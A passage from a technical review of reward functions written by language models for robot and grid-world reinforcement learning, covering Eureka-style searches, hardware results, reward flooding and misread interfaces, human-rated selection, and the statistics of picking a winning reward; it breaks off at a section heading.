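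Here $v$ is the forward speed, $h$ is the torso's height, $d$ measures its tilt and $c$ is the size of the change in action since the last step. $L$ is 1 when every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Because the factors multiply, running at the right speed can't make up for a dangerous posture. A torso 10 cm too low reduces the reward by about 39%, and a joint outside its limits reduces it to zero for that step.

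This is good evidence that the instruction mattered, though the comparison covers only one final reward of each kind. Whoever wrote the instruction also deserves part of the credit, since it specified for GPT-4 which quantities to control and the right torso height.

The table also shows that most of the improvement over the human design appeared when GPT-4 chose the randomisation as well as the reward. With the same human-designed randomisation, the generated reward reached 1.35 m/s and the human-written one 1.32, a negligible difference. When GPT-4 did not receive the tested ranges for the randomisation, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, and many triggered the motors' protective cut-off. The researchers report that, across several real surfaces, their policies ran 34% faster and 20% farther than the human-designed baseline.

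Ma and colleagues also tested the method on the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with three fingers and a thumb. The hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible, and its policy received joint angles but no information about the cube's position. The best of the 16 policies turned the cube 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 radians for the human-designed baseline. That is 2.9 times as much rotation, or 190% more, though Ma and colleagues describe it as nearly 300% more.

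The average of the 16 policies is a fairer comparison, since the researchers found the best one only by testing them all on the real hand. On average, the policies turned the cube 4.67 radians but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the baseline held it for the full 20 seconds. Results also varied widely among the policies.

In a third task, the Go1 balanced on a yoga ball. No earlier design existed for comparison, and the simulator treated the soft ball as rigid. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where it was loosely strapped to a person in case it fell, and for more than four minutes in outdoor tests.

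### Touch sensors and a prompt that did not transfer

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a failed replication. The researchers wanted a four-fingered Allegro Hand with touch sensors to rotate an object while holding it clear of the palm, with the hand facing up or down. The simulated environment had more than 70 variables.

Using the original Eureka prompt, the researchers had five language models write 100 rewards each. None of the 500 rewards solved the task, and the best policy completed less than a fifth of a rotation per episode. The search was smaller than the one Ma and colleagues ran, with 20 candidates instead of 80 and a short training run for each. But the same search worked after the researchers changed the prompt, so its size was not the only problem.

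Field and colleagues made two changes. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to whatever reward the model has written, but the scale of generated rewards varies so widely that this bonus can be far too large or far too small. The first change was to let the model choose the weights of the success bonus and of a penalty for ending the episode early. The second was to list every variable's name and type in the prompt, which greatly reduced coding errors. The first change alone worked for only two of the five models, and the second alone did not work for any. With both changes, every model produced some rewards that worked, and the solve rate ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 to 84% for GPT-4o.

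The researchers trained policies on the best rewards and then trained a second set of policies to imitate them from touch and joint positions alone. They ran three of these on the real hand, along with a policy trained on a human-written reward from earlier work by some of the same researchers:

| Reward written by | Full rotations per episode | Seconds before the episode ended (maximum 30) |
|---|---|---|
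| Human experts | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

This is probably the best hardware evidence for generated reward code itself. Field and colleagues kept the curriculum and the imitation stage from the earlier work, so the reward was the main change. But GPT-4o's reward beat the human one in only three of the six combinations of palm direction and rotation axis, and the other two models' rewards each did so in four. The policies did best when the palm faced up and the object turned about the vertical axis. In simulation, the human reward had produced longer episodes. The researchers suggest that the faster policies were sensitive to small changes in contact, and that real touch sensors gave smoother signals that helped them react in time.

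### Other recent evidence

*DexSim2Real* (2026) reports a higher success rate for its own method than for DrEureka, one of its baselines, on six real-robot tasks. The size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives the same average lead, 13.1 percentage points, over both DrEureka and another system that it calls the best baseline. It also lists a 9.4-point lead on in-hand rotation among its largest gains, although this is below the average.

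*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested reward code on recordings of a real robot without training any policies. People steered a mobile robot through successful and failed attempts at tasks such as picking up a cube, and the generated rewards scored each recording. Rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt scored the success above the failure only about 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With guidance from the paper's own model of the task, this rose to 96.5%. The weak one-attempt result fits with the weak first drafts in Eureka's evaluation, though a reward that ranks human-steered recordings badly might still train a good policy.

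Researchers also still use hand-written rewards. *DexFlyWheel* (2025) used them to train two robot arms with dexterous hands, which lifted an object together in 78% of real-world attempts and handed it over in 63%. The paper leaves generated rewards to future work.

For simulated Shadow Hand tasks, *GenDexHand* (2025) used a language model to write both the dense reward and the function that checks whether the policy has succeeded, so a person doesn't need to supply $F$. But if the model misunderstands the task, it can make the same mistake in both functions, and a high success rate would not reveal it.

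## What a task description leaves out

A task description such as "make the humanoid run" fits many behaviours because it leaves out the speed, the gait, how hard the feet may hit the ground, how much energy the motors may use and what the robot must not touch. People omit these details because a human listener would fill them in. A language model that writes a reward function has to supply them as formulas and numbers, and any quantity it omits effectively has a weight of zero. If stamping makes the robot slightly faster and the code has no penalty for hard footfalls, the policy will probably learn to stamp.

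Here are two invented reward functions that a language model could reasonably write for that sentence:

```python
# A
upright = 1.0 if torso_height > 1.0 else 0.0
reward = forward_speed * upright

# B
pace = exp(-abs(forward_speed - 3.0))
effort = 0.001 * sum(torque ** 2)
reward = pace * torso_upright - effort   # torso_upright: 1 vertical, 0 flat
```

Reward A has no upper limit on speed and no penalty for effort. It would probably train the humanoid to take long leaps forward, with its arms flailing, its motors near their limits and its torso just above one metre. Reward B would train an upright jog at about 3 m/s, but only if the effort weight is right. For an upright humanoid, the pace term is 0.05 at a standstill and 1 at 3 m/s. If the effort penalty per step is over 0.95 higher for running than for standing, the humanoid gets more reward by standing still. Neither function depends on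 which foot touches the ground, so hopping on one leg could satisfy both.

The task metric may not pick the version that the user had in mind either. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) scores a simulated humanoid by its average forward speed, or zero if it falls within 1,000 steps. Under this hand-written metric, A would most likely beat B, however strange the running looked. In a real case from *ICPL* (2024), the task was to make a humanoid jump, and some generated rewards produced a "leg-lift jump" that got it off the ground but did not look like a human jump. A search that checked only whether the humanoid left the ground would probably have selected that jump.

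### Success without following the instruction

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much success and faithfulness to the instruction can differ. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. A policy trained on Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead, which counted as a success.

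Their system, RDA, adds a VLM that evaluates the trained policies. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, each with terms for the subtasks. After training, GPT-5 receives images from three attempts by each policy and the values of the reward terms. It scores each subtask as failed (0), partly done (0.5) or done (1) and explains why. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to reword a subtask and revise the code. A run has five iterations.

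In the package task, one early policy made the robot lean its torso on the box. GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face" at 0.5, with a comment that the hand contact was weak. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so one well-placed hand was no longer enough. However, the printed code computes "contact" from how close each hand is to the middle of the rear face, so the robot could still push with its torso while its hands hover near that point.

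RDA and Eureka used the same language model, instructions and computing budget. The tasks were 12 tabletop ones from ManiSkill and four from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a whole humanoid body:

| Reward | ManiSkill: faithfulness | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: faithfulness | HumanoidBench: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, shaped | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
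| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The faithfulness scores come from another VLM, GPT-4.1. It rated five videos of each policy four times on a scale from 1 to 5, for 60 ratings per task across three training seeds. Lee and colleagues don't report having people check these ratings. They say they divided the average rating by 5, which can't give a score below 0.2. But they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task, so they must have rescaled the ratings in some other way.

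A bigger concern is that RDA selects rewards using a VLM's scores, and another VLM from the same company then grades the result. Eureka's search didn't use VLM scores, so some of the gap between RDA and Eureka could reflect biases the two VLMs share. Still, the package task alone shows that success rate misses part of the instruction. RDA's policies reached full success in an early iteration with a faithfulness score of 0.30, and later revisions raised that score to 0.68. Success rate couldn't have guided those revisions because it was already at its maximum.

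The package instruction did mention maintaining contact. Eureka received the same sentence, but its feedback consisted of success rates and reward statistics, which can be much the same for a throw and a push. So a written requirement can still get lost if nothing in the search measures it.

### Gaits that users asked for

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, tested requests that are mostly about how to move, such as making a four-legged robot trot or a simulated "ant" crawl sideways like a crab. In their example of a failure, a robot that should trot instead pulls itself forward with its front legs and drags its hind legs, but still earns a high reward.

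Like RF-Agent, ROOT keeps a tree of the reward functions it has tried, and it adds a VLM's description of the videos to each entry. Before each new attempt, one language-model role proposes which earlier reward to revise and how, a second criticises the proposal, and a third writes the final plan.

The researchers compared ROOT with five other methods on seven simulated tasks. They used three kinds of evidence:

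- Three VLMs, none of which took part in the search, rated the videos from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14 and the best baseline 3.56.
- A program scored the movement from simulator data, such as which feet touched the ground together. ROOT came first or second on all seven tasks.
- People compared pairs of videos for three of the behaviours. They preferred ROOT to the pooled baselines in 51% to 63% of comparisons, not counting ties.

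The human result is the weakest of the three, since 51% is barely different from an even split. The VLM ratings also look unreliable. On the trotting task, they were nearly equal for the template method of Yu and colleagues (4.61) and ROOT (4.67), but the program gave the two methods 9.8% and 86.8%. The program multiplies scores for survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness, so a good trot at the wrong speed can score close to zero, which might explain part of the difference. On the crab crawl, Text2Reward scored higher than ROOT on foot contacts, 65% to 48%, but the VLMs and the human raters preferred ROOT. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of score is enough by itself.

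Removing the record of earlier attempts cut average accuracy on three of the tasks from 51% to 11%, and removing the videos as well cut it to 2%. These drops are large, but the reported spread comes from repeated tests of one selected policy, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between searches.

### Driving and human ratings

Good driving is even harder to specify than a trot. Hazra and colleagues cite Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can tell. A passenger can say which of two drives felt better but would struggle to write a formula for good driving. Hazra and colleagues' system, REvolve, therefore uses people's choices as the task metric.

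Each generation has 16 reward functions and a policy trained on each, as in Eureka. Ten people then watch 20 pairs of video clips each, 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better clip or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects of the driving that were good or need work. The choices become scores through the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. If two policies have scores $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

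$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison, the program adds 32 times the difference between the actual and the expected result to $A$'s score, so beating a strong opponent raises it most. Rewards with high scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. GPT-4 either changes one term of a parent or combines terms from two parents, and its prompt includes the ticked comments.

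After seven generations, a new group of people compared the best policies from each method. In the driving simulator, a human driver scored 1586, REvolve 1575, Eureka with the same kind of human feedback 1499, and a reward that experts had tuned by grid search 1397. By the formula, people should prefer REvolve to Eureka about 61% of the time. A version of REvolve guided by a hand-written metric instead of human choices scored 1529, so people should prefer the human-guided version to it about 57% of the time. Surprisingly, the human-guided version also did better on the hand-written metric. Hazra and colleagues ran only two random seeds, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

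The near-human rating also applies only to what people could see in short clips. Hazra and colleagues trained new policies on REvolve's best reward in a second environment with heavier traffic. The policies lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision module failed to detect oncoming cars, which would mean the reward did not cause the failures.

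### A written reward as evidence

All of these systems train each policy as if its reward code were exactly right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives an example in which Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that maximizes the reward as written drives straight through it.

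The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that work well on her own maps. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she had in mind. Then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[w^{*\top} \phi(\xi)]\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is a path the robot takes in $\tilde{M}$ when it follows $\tilde{w}$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, such as the number of steps on grass. $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability for each possible $w^*$. Since no path in $\tilde{M}$ crosses lava, the lava feature is always zero and its weight has no effect on the formula. Her reward is therefore equally good evidence for a lava weight of −100 and for one of +100.

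The robot samples several sets of weights from this distribution and scores each step of a possible path by the lowest reward that any of them gives. It avoids lava because some of the samples penalise lava heavily. In simple grid worlds, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a terrain classifier trained without examples of lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid a pot of gold that Alice had never thought of. Their method also assumes that the designer's errors follow no systematic pattern. This assumption seems a poor fit for generated code, since a language model that omits contact forces once may well omit them every time. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

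### Asking, commenting and writing more

Clarifying questions take few resources because they can come before any training. RDA's prompt rules them out by requiring the model to return only a block of code. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested a robot that asks people to compare behaviours and points out the features its current reward leaves unclear. This method recovered the true reward faster than standard preference questions, both in simulation and in a user study. But it takes the list of unclear features as given, so it cannot ask about something nobody has thought of, such as a leg-lift jump. The experiments also covered only tabletop tasks with few features.

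Comments between rounds avoid this difficulty because people react to behaviour they can see. In the first round of the jumping experiment, a volunteer rejected the leg-lift jump and chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later rounds turned this into a human-like jump. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared a jump developed this way with the jump from the reward GPT-4o chose as the best of 30, and GPT-4o's choice got 3 of 20 votes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human judgment, because the human-guided search also had several rounds of revision. Ma and colleagues tried human comments with Eureka as well. The drawback is the human labour and computing time required. One seven-generation run of REvolve needs about 1,400 human comparisons and, for driving, two weeks on 16 graphics processors.

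Writing a longer description takes almost no effort and can help a lot, as DrEureka's safety instruction shows, but it isn't always enough. In the ROOT experiments, every method received a description of a canter that listed the order in which the legs should move, yet accuracy ranged from 0.8% for Eureka to about 71% for the best methods. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) separates the goal of a task from how it should be done. A programmer writes the task reward, and a language model adds a second reward for the user's preferences.

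### How much general knowledge fills in

Language models may fill most gaps in a task description correctly without help, because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people run, drive and handle objects. Hazra and colleagues give this "commonsense" as a reason for using them. The ManiSkill results offer some support, since Eureka's rewards scored 0.87 for faithfulness with short instructions and no visual feedback, well above the human-written rewards. *Masked IRL* (2025) applies the same ability to vague commands. Given "Stay away" and a demonstration that curves around a table, a language model can infer that the user means the table.

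This evidence is weaker than it looks, because short tabletop tasks leave few ways to succeed while doing something odd, and because GPT-4.1 rated the videos against the written instruction, so nothing prompted it to mark down a policy for anything the instruction left out. In RDA, GPT-5 wrote the first reward for plugging in a charger from a one-sentence task description and a success condition. It added terms for approaching the charger, grasping it, holding it steadily and lining it up with the socket, which are all steps that success requires. It added no terms for how hard the robot may press or what it may knock against on the way.

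A description of what a behaviour looks like also doesn't specify which reward formula will produce it. The prompt for ROOT's language model included the footfall order of a canter. Without videos or a record of earlier attempts, the policy trained on the model's rewards had a canter accuracy of 1.4%, compared with 70.5% for the full system.

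## Recurring defects in generated reward code

Generated reward code can also fail on tasks whose descriptions omit nothing important. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where success is unambiguous. In the DoorKey-8×8 world, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The environment gives a reward only for reaching the goal, and agents trained with PPO on that reward alone succeeded in 2.3% of attempts.

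The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, write a Python function that computes a new reward after every step. The function receives the agent's observation, its last action, the original reward and extra facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. It can also store values until the episode ends, so it can give a bonus for the key only once.

The researchers found two recurring defects in the generated functions they read. In reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. Other functions used the environment's interface incorrectly, for example by assigning the wrong meaning to an action number. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. The audit was descriptive, so it doesn't establish how common each defect is.

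### Payments that outweigh the goal

In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the generated function added 0.02 for every forward step. This looks harmless next to a goal worth up to 1. But the discount factor was 0.99, so an agent that keeps walking and never finishes can collect up to

$$0.02 + 0.02 \cdot 0.99 + 0.02 \cdot 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2$$

An agent that reaches the goal on its 40th step collects 0.66 in step rewards and at most 0.68 for the goal after discounting, or about 1.34 in total. An agent that keeps walking without reaching the goal passes this total after about 110 steps.

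A real agent also has to turn, which earns no reward. If an agent that finishes and one that never does spend the same share of their steps moving forward, the one that never finishes still gets more reward as long as that share is above about one half. The trained agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of attempts. Halving the bonus to 0.01 would have been barely enough to make finishing the better choice. Even then, training might have gone wrong, because an untrained agent collects the bonus from the first episode but hardly ever reaches the goal.

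Potential-based shaping would have prevented this. The designer writes a potential function $\Phi(s)$ that estimates how good each state is, and moving from state $s$ to $s'$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Over an episode, the discounted terms cancel except for the starting state's $-\Phi(s_0)$, provided that every terminal state has a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) specifies. Every behaviour from the same start therefore gets the same addition, and the best policy stays the best even if $\Phi$ is badly wrong. A fixed reward per forward step doesn't fit this form, because an agent could return to its starting square with a net gain. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to terms that lack this form. They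 also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that training will find the best policy, and it doesn't cover systems with free-form reward code, such as Eureka and Text2Reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that designers of such systems either use potentials or explain why they need the more general form.

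Milestone bonuses have a similar weakness if the agent can reach the milestone more than once. For example, a function might give 0.2 for picking up the key without recording that it has already given the bonus. MiniGrid agents can drop objects, so the agent can earn the bonus every two steps by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it, for a discounted total of about 10.

Hand-written rewards have had the same defect. *ELLA* (2021) cites an earlier agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal, collecting reward on each lap. ELLA gives an agent bonuses for completing simpler instructions on the way to a harder one. To prevent such loops, it subtracts all the bonuses at the last step of a successful episode, scaled up to undo the discounting. For example, a bonus of 0.2 at step 10 becomes a deduction of 0.27 at step 40. The agent keeps its bonuses in failed episodes,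 so they must also be small enough that collecting them forever is worth less than succeeding.

### Penalties and mismatched scales

Penalties can lead an agent to end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, includes a minimal example with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. If the reward is −1 per step, the best policy is to end the episode immediately, whereas a reward of +1 per step makes it best to keep alternating. DERAIL uses this environment to test algorithms that learn from demonstrations, but reward code can have the same flaw. If a walking robot's reward consists only of penalties and a fall ends the episode, falling immediately may result in a smaller total penalty than walking imperfectly for another 900 steps.

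Badly placed penalties can also harm the training of a language model. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a generated reward that added 3 for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and subtracted 1 otherwise, whether or not the answer was right. The model learned to write short, incomplete derivations. The paper attributes this to such penalties dominating training before the model has found any behaviour that gets a high reward, and recommends keeping a reward for correctness active throughout.

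Even sensible terms can interfere with each other if their sizes don't match. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, give the example of a reward for pushing an object to a target:

$$r = -d + \begin{cases} b & \text{if the robot is touching the object} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

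Here $d$ is the object's distance from the target. The researchers tested the reward on a point moving in a plane, with the object attached so that the agent always received the bonus $b$. The agent learned well with $b = 1$, but its success rate was much lower with $b = 10$. In episodes of fixed length, a constant bonus doesn't change which behaviour is best, but a large one makes the rewards nearly equal relative to their size, so it is harder for the learning algorithm to distinguish good positions from bad ones. If reaching the target ends the episode, a large bonus also rewards the agent for delaying.

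To fix this, Turcato and colleagues compute the success reward from the other terms. It equals ten times the maximum episode length, multiplied by the sum of the positive bonuses at that step, or by 1 if that sum is less than 1. In a 200-step episode with bonuses of 1 per step, the success reward is 2,000, while the bonuses total at most 200. This assumes that the bonuses don't shrink as the robot approaches success. When Field and colleagues had the language model scale Eureka's success bonus, they did not tell it what counted as success.

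Reward terms can also be too small. Wang and colleagues found few clear cases of this, partly because weak bonuses are hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to learn, as both leave the agent with little reward and few successes.

A badly scaled term does not always ruin a policy. Xie and colleagues print a reward function that GPT-4 wrote for opening a cabinet door. It gives 1.0 at every step when the door is still, even if the door is closed, and much less for moving the door a little. The expert's function for the same task rewards stillness only after the door is open. Yet Xie and colleagues also show a policy trained on code of this kind, written without a worked example, successfully opening the door.

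*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) helps explain results like this. It proves that an error in a reward can slow learning, make no real difference or help, depending on the initial policy and the learning algorithm. The proofs cover policy gradient methods, which include PPO, and the paper applies them to language models. An engineer who spots a flawed term in reward code therefore still has to check whether it harms the trained policy.

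### Code that misreads the environment

In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward. The generated functions sometimes treated these numbers as directions of movement. Code with this mistake runs without an error message but rewards the agent for the wrong actions.

Other mistakes about the environment crash the program. Xie and colleagues checked 100 functions that GPT-4 had written without a worked example or error feedback, and 87 ran correctly. Nine of the 13 failures came from mistakes about the environment. Six of those functions used an attribute that belonged to a different kind of object, and three used one that didn't exist. Of the other four failures, three had faulty syntax or array shapes, and one imported the wrong package.

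Giving the model less code to write reduces such errors. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, the paper that introduced CARD, compared how often code from four systems failed to run. The template method of Yu and colleagues failed least often, and Text2Reward failed most often, frequently because of undefined variables.

Errors that don't stop the code from running are harder to catch, and some interfaces make them more likely. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which uses a language model to write rewards for Minecraft, gives the model angles measured from two different directions. Angles to nearby objects are measured from the direction the agent currently faces, while angles in its position history are measured from the direction it faced at the start. Code that subtracted one from the other would run but produce a meaningless number. The system has a language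 model criticise and revise the reward code before training.

A complete description of the interface seems to prevent most of these errors. After Wang and colleagues gave the model the meaning of all seven actions, every number in the observation and every available field, every first draft and final version passed an automated check for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. The check wouldn't catch a valid action number used with the wrong meaning, although the fuller prompt presumably made that less likely.

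### Repairing the code

Wang and colleagues treat a faulty reward as a program to debug. They train an agent on it for 500 episodes, then a script computes the average reward and the success rate. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the script warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku receives the warning, the numbers, its old code and a short list of common defects, and rewrites the function. After at most three rounds, the researchers train a new agent on the final function for 3,000 episodes.

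In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first draft gave the agent a reward of 0.01 for every step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of attempts. Haiku removed this reward and added a bonus for moving farther right than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger milestone bonuses then raised it to 78%. The last revision dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised long periods without progress. After full training, the agent succeeded in 99% of attempts.

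The table gives average success rates over ten runs for six of the nine grid worlds:

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
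| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The 58.3% average for first drafts on DoorKey-8×8 combines mostly very good and very bad results, with a standard deviation of 47 points. To find the cause, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds. The choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation (uncertainty interval 66% to 100%), so bad results on this task came mainly from bad code rather than unlucky training.

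Reward shaping hurt performance on LavaGap, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava. The agent trained without shaping already succeeded in almost two thirds of attempts, so extra rewards may have had less room to improve its performance and could still worsen it. This is a guess, because the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. On FourRooms, even the human-written reward did worse than no shaping.

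### How much the diagnosis contributed

The 1,500 extra training episodes given to agents with revised rewards don't explain their gains. With the same total of 4,500 episodes, agents trained without reward shaping reached 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8, and agents trained on first-draft rewards reached 57.9%.

The list of common defects mattered more than the specific warnings. When Wang and colleagues gave Haiku only the scores and asked for a better reward function, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding back the list without the specific warnings raised success to 87.6% and 70.7%. The remaining difference from the full system was too small to distinguish from chance.

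Since the list is the same for every task, it could just as well go into the first prompt. The researchers tried this, together with the complete interface description. Haiku's first drafts then did about 21 points better than before on both tasks. They repeated the test with two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Model | Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
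| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. The test had little power, so this doesn't show that revision is useless. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four runs and left the other six unchanged. Four changes in the same direction happen by chance one time in eight, which becomes a p-value of 0.75 after correction, so no result could have been significant with only four changed runs.

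The 86.7% on KeyCorridor is also probably too high. In five smaller reruns with the same default settings, the system averaged between 35% and 71%. In one of these experiments, the researchers switched off a rule that detects when learning has stalled, and success fell from 71% to 18%. But the rule only applies after 1,000 episodes and the test runs lasted 500, so switching it off could not have caused the drop. Success rates based on three runs of this task can evidently differ by more than 50 points by chance.

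A simple search did at least as well as the diagnosis. In the search, Haiku wrote two reward functions, the program kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice using only the scores. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, the search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 94.6% for the diagnosis, and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 46.5%. Neither difference was statistically clear.

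### False alarms

High reward with few successes can also mean the agent is making progress. If the code gives a reward of 0.5 each for the key and the door, an agent that has learned both but not yet found the goal will trigger the reward hacking warning. The model may then remove the bonuses that got the agent that far. When Wang and colleagues switched this warning off, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, and they suspect the warning had been raising false alarms. However, the result comes from the same three-run experiment in which switching off an inactive rule seemed to lower success by 53 points.

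The evidence for false alarms is much clearer in locomotion tasks. The researchers also tested their system on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that should run or hop forward. These tasks have no success condition, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. Average reward was around 2,000, and the program treated anything above 0.5 as high. This combination triggered a reward-hacking warning in every round, and Haiku kept deleting terms that had been working.

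The effect on performance is less clear. On HalfCheetah, the revised rewards scored 2,040 on average and the first drafts 2,190. On Hopper, the revised rewards scored 525 and the first drafts 485. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

The researchers then replaced the check with one that compares average reward in the first and second halves of the test run. This stopped the false alarms, but the new scores, 2,215 on HalfCheetah and 472 on Hopper, were not clearly better. On Hopper, the number of training episodes mattered far more than the reward code. With no generated reward, extending training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes raised the score from 453 to 882.

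## Choosing rewards by training outcome as a second optimiser

Most of these systems keep the reward whose trained policy scores highest on the task metric $F$. The choice can matter a great deal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, reports one round of a Eureka run on a button-pressing task in which the best of eight rewards trained a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst trained one that never succeeded.

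Choosing rewards by training outcome is itself a form of optimisation. In R2E, the outer loop optimises the task metric $F$, so $F$ shapes the final policy even though, as Chang and colleagues point out, the reinforcement learning algorithm neither observes nor optimises it. If $F$ gives credit for something the designer doesn't want, rewards that produce it are more likely to be selected.

A winning score can be misleading because the training run was lucky, because the reward works well only with one learning algorithm, or because $F$ gives high scores to the wrong behaviour. Training again with the winning reward corrects for luck but not for the other two problems.

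### Lucky training runs

Suppose the true quality of 16 candidate rewards, meaning the average $F$ each would reach over many training runs, follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Each candidate gets a single training run, which adds random noise that also has standard deviation $s$. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, or about $1.41s$.

The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be about $2.5s$ better than the average candidate. How much of this lead is real depends on the spread of true quality, $s_q$, and the spread of the noise, $s_e$:

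$$\text{expected true lead} = \text{observed lead} \times \frac{s_q^2}{s_q^2 + s_e^2}$$

With equal spreads the fraction is one half, so the winner is really only about $1.25s$ better than average. Larger searches find better rewards but also exaggerate them more:

| Candidates | Winner's average observed lead | Winner's average true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | $2.5s$ | $1.25s$ |
| 80 | $3.4s$ | $1.7s$ |
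| 400 | $4.2s$ | $2.1s$ |

This is simplified, because Eureka's later batches start from earlier winners and are not fresh draws from the same bell curve. The share of the lead that is due to luck also differs between tasks. In the DoorKey-8×8 grid world, where the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation, nearly all of the lead would be real. On the pot-lifting task, where identical reward code produced success rates with a standard deviation of 47 points, much of the lead could be luck.

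Eureka and R2E evaluate the winning reward with five new training runs, which give a fair estimate of its quality because they were not used to choose it.

However, this corrects only the final score, not the search that led to it. A reward that won an early batch by luck has already served as the starting point for the next batch. Chang and colleagues say that R2E's pool of the five best rewards gives it a consistently rising performance floor, but that floor is based on measured scores, so a mediocre reward can stay in the pool after one lucky run. Retraining the four best rewards three times each and choosing by average score would fix some of these mistakes with 12 extra training runs.

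### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

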